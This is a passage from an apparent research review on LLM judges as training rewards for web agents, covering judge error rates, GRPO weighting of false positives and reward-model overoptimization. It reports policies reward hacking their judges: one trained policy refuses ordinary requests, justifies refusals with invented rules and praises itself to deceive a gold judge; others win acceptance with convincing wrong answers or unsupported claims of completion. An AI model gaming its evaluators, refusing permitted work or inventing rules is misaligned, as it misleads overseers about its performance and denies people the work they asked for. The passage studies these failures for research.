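Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the same values more simply. With n₊ accepted and n₋ rejected attempts, each accepted attempt gets √(n₋/n₊) and each rejected attempt gets −√(n₊/n₋). The size of the advantage therefore depends only on the two counts. A rare success gets a large weight, which helps the model learn from hard tasks when the success is real. Wang and colleagues are concerned that correct guesses, for instance on multiple-choice questions, get the same large weight. The formula also gives this weight to a failure that the judge accepts by mistake.

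GRPO differs from imitation in how it weights a false success. In WebGym's update, a false success on a hard task has the same weight as a real success on an easy one. In GRPO with groups of eight, a false success that is the only attempt the judge accepts in its group has seven times the weight of each real success in a group where the judge accepts seven.

False negatives can also do more harm with GRPO than with imitation. If all eight attempts succeed and the judge wrongly rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update makes its correct actions less probable. Sumyk and Kosovan's view that a false negative mostly slows learning fits imitation better. It does hold for GRPO when the judge rejects the only success in a group, because the system then discards the group and the agent learns nothing from it.

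### One false positive in a failed group

Suppose eight attempts at the dentist task all leave the location set to Quincy. A correct judge rejects all eight, so the rewards are identical and the system discards the group. If the judge instead accepts one attempt because its answer leaves out the name of the town, the system keeps the group and gives +2.65 to the accepted attempt and −0.38 to each of the others.

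The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the update encourages steps that all eight attempts share, such as typing "dentist", about as much as it discourages them. The two effects don't cancel exactly because attempts differ in length and wording. The update mainly reinforces whatever sets the accepted attempt apart, which here is the missing town name. The agent becomes more likely to omit the detail that would have exposed its mistake, and it learns nothing about entering the zip code.

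Every turn of an attempt receives the same advantage. If the accepted attempt also detoured through an irrelevant page, the update encourages the detour along with the misleading answer. Yang and colleagues chose not to divide an attempt's contribution by its number of turns, because dividing would have weakened the signal from long tasks. A false success with 12 turns therefore has more total influence than one with four.

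The update uses clipping, which limits the gain from changing the probability of each token, a small unit of text. However, Wang and colleagues point out that clipping doesn't limit the advantage itself. The full advantage of +2.65 applies at the start of an update, before the probabilities have changed.

Format penalties can also let a group affect training when every attempt in it failed. If one of five attempts gets −1 for repeated format errors and the other four get 0, the advantages are −2 for the first and +0.5 for each of the rest. The four failures get a positive weight just for being in the correct format. This probably helps early in training, when the agent still has to learn to issue valid actions, but it means an attempt can get a positive advantage even if no attempt in the group was accepted.

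How often would a judge's mistakes turn a failed group into a training example? *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of size G has mixed rewards. The paper's formula is

s = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the chance of a reward of 1 for each attempt. If the agent cannot yet do the task at all, p is simply the judge's false-positive rate. For eight attempts, a rate of 5% gives mixed rewards in 34% of groups, and a rate of 20% does so in 83%. A judge that seems fairly accurate on single attempts can therefore supply many misleading groups on tasks that are too hard for the agent.

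These percentages assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same agent attempts the same task eight times. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tests this assumption on maths problems, also with groups of eight. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors by automatic verifiers, reports a correlation of 0.53 for groups of that size, but notes that the shared difficulty of a problem may explain part of it. If a web judge's errors cluster in the same way, fewer failed groups will contain a false positive, but those that do will tend to contain several. When the judge accepts all eight failures, the rewards are identical again and the group has no effect. Researchers have proposed corrections to GRPO for noisy verdicts, but clustering makes it harder for the other attempts in a group to average out an error.

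### Filtering once and training repeatedly

The demonstrations for OpenWebRL came from a single round of filtering. A larger model made four attempts at each of about 15,600 tasks, GPT-4.1 judged them, and Yang and colleagues selected 412 accepted attempts. Some of these may have been false positives, but the larger model did not change in response to the verdicts, so it could not learn to make more of the mistakes that GPT-4.1 accepted. The policy can learn to do so during the main training, because it changes after every iteration.

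An invented example shows why the repetition matters. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and in another 2% it makes a particular mistake that the judge always accepts. The judge rejects a tenth of the successes and all other failures, so its false-positive rate is only about 2%. In each round, the agent learns to reproduce the accepted attempts in the same proportions.

| Rounds of filtering and imitation | Attempts that truly succeed | Attempts that the judge accepts |
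| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 10 | 64% | 94% |
| 20 | 38% | 96% |

The first round greatly improves the agent, even though 18% of the imitated attempts are failures. After that, true success falls while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising. The judge accepts every attempt containing the one mistake it cannot detect, but only 90% of real successes, and this advantage compounds over the rounds. By round 20, nearly every failed attempt contains that mistake, so the judge's false-positive rate is close to 100%. If the judge had accepted every real success, the faulty attempts would have stayed at one in six.

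The numbers are not a forecast, because real updates change a model far less in one round and tasks vary. GRPO also follows a different rule from simple copying. But the feedback is similar. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Training too many times on the same batch of verdicts is a separate risk. Yang and colleagues varied the number of training passes over each batch of attempts before they collected new ones. One pass led to slow learning, and two worked best. With three, training rewards stayed high while success on test tasks peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to reusing attempts that no longer represent the current policy, so it is not direct evidence that the agent had learned to fool the judge, GPT-4.1. They did report reward hacking when they used a weaker model as the judge.

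Some projects combine policy-gradient training with imitation. *OpAgent* (2026) describes a web agent whose developers collected high-reward attempts during reinforcement learning and added them to the supervised training data. In such a system, a false positive can affect the agent twice, first through the policy update and again as an example to imitate.

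## How often judges are wrong, and in which direction

Researchers measure a judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same trajectories. Three benchmarks do this for agents that use websites. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) now serves mainly as a baseline, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested. CUAVerifierBench (Rosset et al., 2026) compares the Universal Verifier with the WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge. OSReward (Sun et al., 2026) gives 27 models the same simple judging task.

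| | AgentRewardBench | CUAVerifierBench | OSReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories | 1,302 | 140 internal, 106 external | 1,019 |
| Real successes | 27% | About 58% internal, 17% external | 43% |
| Agents | Four models | One small model, Fara-7B | Four model families |
| Setting | Web | Web | Web, phone and desktop |
| Judges | 12 | Three designs, two of them run on two models | 27 models, one design |

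The success shares for CUAVerifierBench are estimates worked out from its published accuracy and error rates.

### Twelve judges below 70% precision

AgentRewardBench takes 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks, ranging from WebArena's shops and forums to office work on ServiceNow, a business software platform. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning of each run and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Three of the 12 language-model judges came from earlier projects, and the other nine used the single-call design of Lù and colleagues with different models and inputs.

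The main measure was precision, the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded. The best judge, GPT-4o reading the final page's accessibility tree, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures. It recognised 83.1% of the real successes. The weakest judge, which read summaries of how the pages changed, had a precision of 52.5%. The GPT-4o judge's precision was 94.6% on basic ServiceNow tasks but 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where many tasks require the agent to interpret pictures.

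When a judge has 70% precision, 30% of the runs it accepts are failures, which is different from accepting 30% of all failures. If the test runs had the same 27% success rate as the whole collection, the best judge accepted about 14% of failed runs and the weakest about 28%. Failures were so common that even 14% of them made up a large part of what the best judge accepted.

The errors also affected the ranking of agents. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge reversed the order, scoring them at 50.0% and 52.6%. This is the kind of reversal that makes a reward hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The judge's scores differ by only 2.6 points, with fewer than 100 tasks per agent, so the reversal could be chance. But the judge overstated the GPT-4o agent's success by about 8 points and the Qwen2.5-VL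 agent's by about 19, and such uneven errors can easily change a ranking. WebArena's own programs also ranked Qwen2.5-VL first, because they missed real successes.

### What the design and the model each contribute

Rosset and colleagues tested three designs on runs by Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled the internal set. Contractors working through the company Browserbase labelled the external set, with two people assessing each run. The table gives error rates for the outcome, not the process.

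| Judge | Model | Internal FPR | Internal FNR | External FPR | External FNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager evaluator | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager evaluator | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

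The false-positive rate of 0.01 in the last row is the least reliable of these numbers. The lead researcher checked the Universal Verifier against the internal labels while revising it over 32 experiments, so the verifier was partly tuned to that set. The set also contains only about 59 failed runs, so even a judge that accepted none of them could have a true false-positive rate of around 5%. The external figure of 0.08 is a better guide to how the verifier would do on new tasks.

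Moving the two older designs to GPT-5.2 cut their false-positive rates sharply but made them reject more real successes. WebJudge's overall agreement with the internal labels fell from a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.33. The Universal Verifier scored 0.64. Rosset and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes from its design, not the underlying model.

Other experiments with the Universal Verifier suggest that both its design and the underlying model matter. With GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of failures on the internal set, not far below the 45% for the WebVoyager evaluator on the same model. It rejected only half as many successes as that evaluator, so the design clearly helped. But the false-positive rate came close to zero only with stronger models, and was lowest with GPT-5.2. OSReward provides independent evidence that GPT-5.2 is strict. Given a plain prompt and the last five screenshots,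 the model accepted only 7.8% of failures there and rejected 27% of successes, close to the Universal Verifier's external error rates. The two sets of runs differ too much for a direct comparison, but some of the verifier's strictness probably comes from GPT-5.2.

Rosset and colleagues also used their Universal Verifier to score nearly 3,000 further runs and compared the results with those of the judges that three benchmarks normally use. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the usual judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. For a stronger agent built on GPT-5, the rates were 90.6% and 71.0%.

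On Online-Mind2Web, the usual judge accepted 23% of the Fara-7B runs that the Universal Verifier rejected, and 49% of the rejected runs from GPT-5, the stronger agent. Nearly all of this increase could come from the Universal Verifier rejecting real successes, since a stronger agent has more of them to reject. At the verifier's external error rates, about 40% of the rejected GPT-5 runs would be real successes, compared with about 5% of the rejected Fara-7B runs. The increase therefore doesn't establish that a stronger agent fails in more convincing ways.

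### Twenty-seven models on one task

OSReward compares different models using the same judge design. Sun and colleagues collected new runs on live websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu, some as long as 100 steps. Three people labelled each run independently. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided. The process took about 800 hours of human work, and the final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures.

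The researchers also assembled a hard set of 284 runs, most of which the three annotators had disagreed on. Many of these runs failed but have records that look like those of completed tasks. The table shows five of the 27 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy, hard set | Failures accepted, hard set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
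| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 63.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 39.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 98.5% |

On the full set, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, came close to the 90% accuracy that Sun and colleagues call a common working standard for training rewards. On the hard set, its accuracy dropped to 69.7%, and it recognised about 70% of the successes and about 70% of the failures. A program that always answered "fail" would be about as accurate, because failures make up 70% of the hard set, but it would never recognise a success. The average model scored 52%, and the most lenient accepted nearly every hard failure as a success.

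A judge's accuracy depends on the mix of runs it receives. GPT-4o accepts about a third of failed runs in the full set and more than four-fifths in the hard set. The researchers chose the hard runs for their difficulty, so the hard-set figures don't estimate how often judges err in ordinary use. The mix matters in training because the policy produces the runs, and the mix changes as the policy does.

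Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the human-written checks of three older benchmarks. The best judges' agreement with the checks was nearly 90% on phone tasks, within about six points of 90% on web tasks, and much lower on desktop tasks. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge accepted and the check rejected. The false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 for runs longer than 16 steps. The last five screenshots often don't show whether an agent completed every part of a long task. Some of the disagreements may be errors in the checks.

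### Why most judges are lenient

Across the 27 models, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. Part of the imbalance is because OSReward has more failures than successes. Even after adjusting for that, judges as a group were about 2.3 times as likely to accept a given failure as to reject a given success.

In two-thirds of all errors, the agent stopped before reaching the goal but the judge accepted the run anyway, typically because the agent claimed to have finished. In one case, the task required the agent to run a particular command in a terminal. The command never appeared on the screen, but the judge accepted the agent's convincing account of its work. In other false acceptances, the agent took a wrong action but the record looked plausible, as when it presented a documentary from 2017 as recently popular.

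Leniency is common across model families, but a developer can choose a judge that more often errs by rejecting successes. GPT-5.2's error rates imply about 119 rejected successes and 45 accepted failures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also leans towards rejection. Sun and colleagues therefore cannot be right that accepting unfinished tasks is the leading error of every judge.

The researchers attribute the leniency to judges' reliance on the agent's own text, since removing that text flipped 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots flipped only 5–7%. When Sun and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on identical input, with some randomness in the model's output, 6–9% of verdicts flipped. Changing the screenshots therefore flipped no more verdicts than rerunning the judges did, and removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions flipped only slightly more, at 11.6%.

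These tests show that the text influences verdicts, but not that it makes judges lenient. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the text, so on typical runs it helps judges more than it misleads them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence, finding that the agent's stated reasoning alone can change a judge's verdict. The explanation also fits the failures on the hard set, where judges were better at catching planning mistakes than misread screens. Planning mistakes are often visible in the agent's text, but a judge can detect a misread screen only by reading the screen correctly itself.

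Comments from a third party can also influence a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that use tools to gather their own evidence. The researchers added a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run, saying that the agent might not have finished. This flipped roughly one in ten correct verdicts, and tool access did not protect any of the models. The remark suggested failure, so these judges seem open to suggestion in general, not only to an agent's claims of success.

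### When a high catch rate is not detection

A judge can catch many failures by rejecting a lot of runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this in a simulated customer-support desk by taking correct runs and inserting one fault into each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The 300 faulty runs could then be compared with the correct runs they came from.

One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types left that reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

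When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge flagged one of the promises every time, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

This was a small model in a text-only setting, so the percentages may not carry over to web judges, but the method does. For example, one could test whether a web judge recognises an unsorted product list by giving it pairs of runs that differ only in whether the list is sorted. Overall error rates cannot show this, because a judge may reject the failed run for an unrelated reason.

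### From error rates to precision

If q is the agent's true success rate, a judge's precision follows from its two error rates:

precision = q(1 − FNR) / [q(1 − FNR) + (1 − q)FPR].

Suppose an agent succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts. The table applies error rates from the benchmarks to these attempts.

| Judge and test set | FPR | FNR | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
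| WebVoyager evaluator with GPT-4o, internal set | 0.45 | 0.24 | 152 | 360 | About 30% |
| Universal Verifier, internal set | 0.01 | 0.32 | 136 | 8 | About 94% |
| Universal Verifier, external set | 0.08 | 0.31 | 138 | 64 | About 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSReward | 0.111 | 0.089 | 182 | 89 | About 67% |

An agent that imitated the runs the WebVoyager evaluator accepted would copy more than two failures for every success. The Universal Verifier's two rows differ mainly because their false-positive rates are seven percentage points apart. Since there are four failures for every success, even this small gap adds 56 failures to the training data.

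Claude Opus 4.8 is close to the 90% accuracy standard, but a third of the runs it accepts here would still be failures. The standard is therefore of little use unless the agent's success rate is also known. With the Universal Verifier's external error rates, about 31% of accepted runs would be real successes for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that succeeds half the time.

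Suppose an agent trained with GRPO cannot do a task at all, and assume again that the judge's errors are independent. A false-positive rate of 0.45 would then give mixed rewards in 99% of groups of eight attempts, compared with 49% at a rate of 0.08 and 8% at a rate of 0.01.

Because the Universal Verifier is strict, it rejects nearly a third of the real successes in both test sets. At that rate, an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts would have about 35 usable successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 50.

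### How reliable the human labels are

All of these error rates are calculated as if the human verdict were correct, but people often disagree about the same run. In OSReward, the three annotators were unanimous on 75% of runs, and pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues report 89.3% agreement, but they measured it only for one agent's runs on WebArena. In the external part of CUAVerifierBench, two annotators agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of runs, with a moderate kappa of 0.57. They agreed even less about how well the agent had carried out the task.

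A more serious complication with the external labels is that annotators could change them after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. They had first judged each run without seeing either. They changed about one in six of their outcome verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier.

The external error rates given above use the labels that annotators gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. Against the labels they gave before seeing it, the verifier's false-positive rate was 0.05 and its false-negative rate was 0.62, so it rejected most of the runs that people had independently considered successful. Its kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators. The claim that it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other holds only for the later labels.

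The annotators may have had good reasons to change their minds. One had accepted an agent's list of services at several UPS locations because they sounded like normal UPS services, then checked the screenshots and found none of those services there. People can evidently be as lenient as models when an answer is plausible. But annotators may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the data are not enough to distinguish deference from genuine correction. Fresh annotators could resolve this by reviewing the disputed runs with the arguments for both verdicts, without knowing which argument came from the verifier.

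Which set of labels is right matters less for the verifier's precision than for the share of real successes it rejects. At a true success rate of 20%, precision is about 66% under the earlier labels and 68% under the later ones. The share of real successes rejected could be between a third and almost two-thirds.

Rosset and colleagues also had one of their experts review 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had labelled as successful, and the expert disputed 8. In one disputed run, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened an item showing a phone screenshot. The researchers call this a false-positive rate of about 0.27, but by the definitions used here it is the share of accepted runs that failed, so the labels would have a precision of about 73%.

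That estimate comes from one reviewer and a small sample, and some of the disputes may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. For example, OSReward's annotators failed an agent that gave a correct answer without confirming it on the screen, but another team might not adopt that rule. If the reviewer was right and the disputed runs are typical, the judges in AgentRewardBench did worse than their scores suggest. A judge's true precision would be closer to 51% than 70%, assuming it accepted disputed and undisputed successes equally often and the original failure labels were correct.

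## What an LLM judge inherits from learned reward models

The error rates above come from fixed collections of runs, but training an agent on a judge's rewards can make the judge's mistakes more common. Researchers first measured this effect carefully on learned reward models for text. Whether their findings apply to a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge depends on what caused the effect.

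### The 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models that answer ordinary written instructions. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled the preferred response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels, using 90% of them for training. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

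They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward used to update those parameters.

To compare weak and strong optimisation, the researchers needed a measure of how far the policy had moved. They used the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the optimised policy π:

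KL = average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses y written by π.

For example, if the optimised policy always gives a response that the starting policy gave one time in 20, the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3.0. For best-of-n, it follows directly from the number of samples: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined the distance as d = √KL and found that these curves fit the gold score R, with the starting policy at 0:

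- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The researchers chose the formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

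One question in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions do not follow the smooth average curve, and the gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

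### One curve in numbers

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They come from the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the assumption that the proxy score grows by 1.2 per unit of distance.

| Samples (n) | KL | Distance d | Proxy score | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
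| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. As the number of samples grows from 6 to 22,000, the proxy score triples, while the true reward rises and then falls back to where it started. Someone who watched only the proxy score would miss the decline, because that score keeps rising after the peak.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches about 1.36 at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. The distances for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

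Larger proxies and more training data led to higher true rewards and smaller declines. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from that point. Like stopping early, the penalty kept the policy closer to the start but didn't improve its true reward at any given distance.

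### Why the true reward rises and then falls

At first, responses with high proxy scores are mostly better responses, so selecting them helps. Some of the gain is always illusory because a high score can also come from luck. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then the share of a gain in the proxy score that is real is

Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

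If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of every gain in the measured reward is a gain in the true reward. The true reward would then keep rising with the measured reward, so this kind of noise cannot explain why it falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the responses the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Length might also have correlated with quality without causing it, for instance because informative answers tend to be long. A policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information.

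They also considered a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect this from the models of 2022, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

### Do the causes apply to a prompted judge?

A prompted judge is a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes reward models, test suites and LLM judges as ways of compressing a rich goal into a limited signal. Even with a good rubric, the verdict depends on how the judge interprets and applies it. The paper adds that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur. However, the judges of web agents make enough errors to make hacking possible.

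The judge usually stays fixed while the policy changes. In OpenWebRL, for example, GPT-4.1 was the judge throughout the main training. With learned reward models, developers can collect human labels on the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that covering a distance d in k such stages would add βd log k to the final true reward if the coefficients stayed the same at every stage. A prompted judge gets no comparable benefit from reading newer runs, because nothing corrects it.

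Some systems let the judge change. WebRL, described in a survey by Hu and colleagues, trains its reward model on the web agent's current trajectories. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself as a reward model that follows a rubric. Such a judge can improve along with the policy, but it may also share the policy's misconceptions.

It is harder to say whether the policy moves into cases that the judge cannot handle. A general model is trained on far more text than any set of preference labels contains, so it has no narrow training set that the policy could obviously leave behind. But developers test the judge on a narrow set of runs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched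 them 51.9% of the time, even though no policy had trained against the judge.

The most general cause of reward hacking is selection, which favours whatever the scorer overrates. By retaining high-scoring responses, training can make a rare error common, as in the earlier example of repeated filtering. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and random noise. In this model, hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while the true reward stays flat or falls. A prompted judge is as open to this as a learned reward model, provided that the policy sometimes produces responses that trigger the bias.

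### Where a prompted judge differs

A learned reward model depends on a limited number of labels, and this dependence has a mathematical form. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. Increasing K helps only until it reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that, the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are best, and further optimisation risks following the proxy's errors. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. The predicted form closely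 fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

A prompted judge's knowledge comes from general training, so it avoids overfitting to a few thousand preference labels. But it also has no M, so a developer cannot use the formula to calculate how far the policy can safely move. Developers may also fit the prompt to labels, as happened for the code directories, without treating those labels as training data.

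A second difference is that developers can give a prompted judge instructions and read its explanation when it errs. A conventional reward model outputs a number, and developers who find a flaw usually have to retrain it. They can simply tell a prompted judge to check the location on a dentist's page, or to ignore claims that no screenshot supports. This makes known flaws easier to fix, but errors that nobody has noticed may remain.

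Developers can also switch to a different judge model halfway through training, or use a second judge to check the first. The benefit depends on whether the two judges have different weaknesses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. According to the paper, having judges vote as a jury does not remove a doubt they share. Training can also turn a tendency in the judge into a consistent behavior in the policy, such as refusing to answer.

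The two kinds of scorer are also becoming less distinct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. This kind of judge combines a prompted model's ability to follow instructions with a learned reward model's role of supplying training rewards.

Selection is a strong reason to expect LLM judges to share this weakness of learned reward models, because a policy trained on any scorer's verdicts will tend to learn that scorer's reproducible errors. Gao and colleagues' curves are only an analogy for prompted judges, because their coefficients depended on the reward model's size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that have no separate reward model, using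 GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The pattern is therefore not limited to one training method. But those methods still fit the policy to a set of preference data, so the result doesn't show when true performance would peak under a judge that reads screenshots.

### Reasoning judges and their gold standard

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with modern language models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first, a skill learned partly by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then used GRPO to train three language models on the judges' scores.

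All the policies trained on non-reasoning judges ended in severe reward hacking. Their scores from the training judge approached the maximum, while those from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, much as in 2022, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four weights tested. Rubrics written by the gold judge improved agreement, but the policies still exploited the judge.

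On the graphs, reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem, because the gold scores kept rising. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues manually inspected about 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added text praising its own response. It had learned to deceive the gold judge, which gave these poor responses high scores that the experiment used as ground truth.

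The judge's ability to follow instructions did not prevent this. Its prompt already included a rule to give very low scores to responses designed to win high ones. Even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to target the exact pattern they had found, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it.

The trick also worked with a different judge and format on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with one from a baseline model. On its creative-writing questions, the deceptive policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On harder technical questions it scored only 39.1%, but a policy trained on a judge that compared pairs of responses reached 86.2% there, again with manipulative text. Policies built on the other two starting models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the trick does not always transfer this well. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, which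 may have made the transfer easier.

Agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict any of this:

| Judge | Agreement with gold | Gold score of the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.86 | Keeps rising, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.86 | Stays low, despite high scores from the training judge |

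Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. Another explanation seems at least as likely. A judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning may also have copied its blind spots, so the same tricks fool both. If the training judge hasn't copied them, the policy finds tricks that fool only that judge, and the gold judge detects them.

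Nearly all these judges were trained on gold labels, which makes them closer to learned reward models than to the judges of web agents. One experiment instead prompted the original Qwen3-4B to act as a reasoning judge, without fine-tuning. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but their gold scores improved only a little. This shows that a prompted judge can also give rising scores to policies that barely improve according to a better judge. The experiment does not show gold scores rising and then falling, and the judge was small.

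For web agents, the study is most relevant to how developers check their results. They often train an agent on one language model's verdicts and test it with another's. If the two models share weaknesses, both scores can rise while the agent gets worse. Liu and colleagues noticed this problem only by reading the responses.

### Wrong answers in a convincing format

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case with an ordinary prompted judge, found by accident during a project on other questions. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, and GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each answer with a reference answer. About 400 steps into training, the model's measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of questions not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

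On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer or its main words. Of the accepted answers, 85% lacked the reference answer. Su's opening summary applies the 6.7% figure to accepted answers alone, but in the post's table it is a share of all responses. Su does not explain why the 31.3% acceptance rate is so far below the peak on the training graph.

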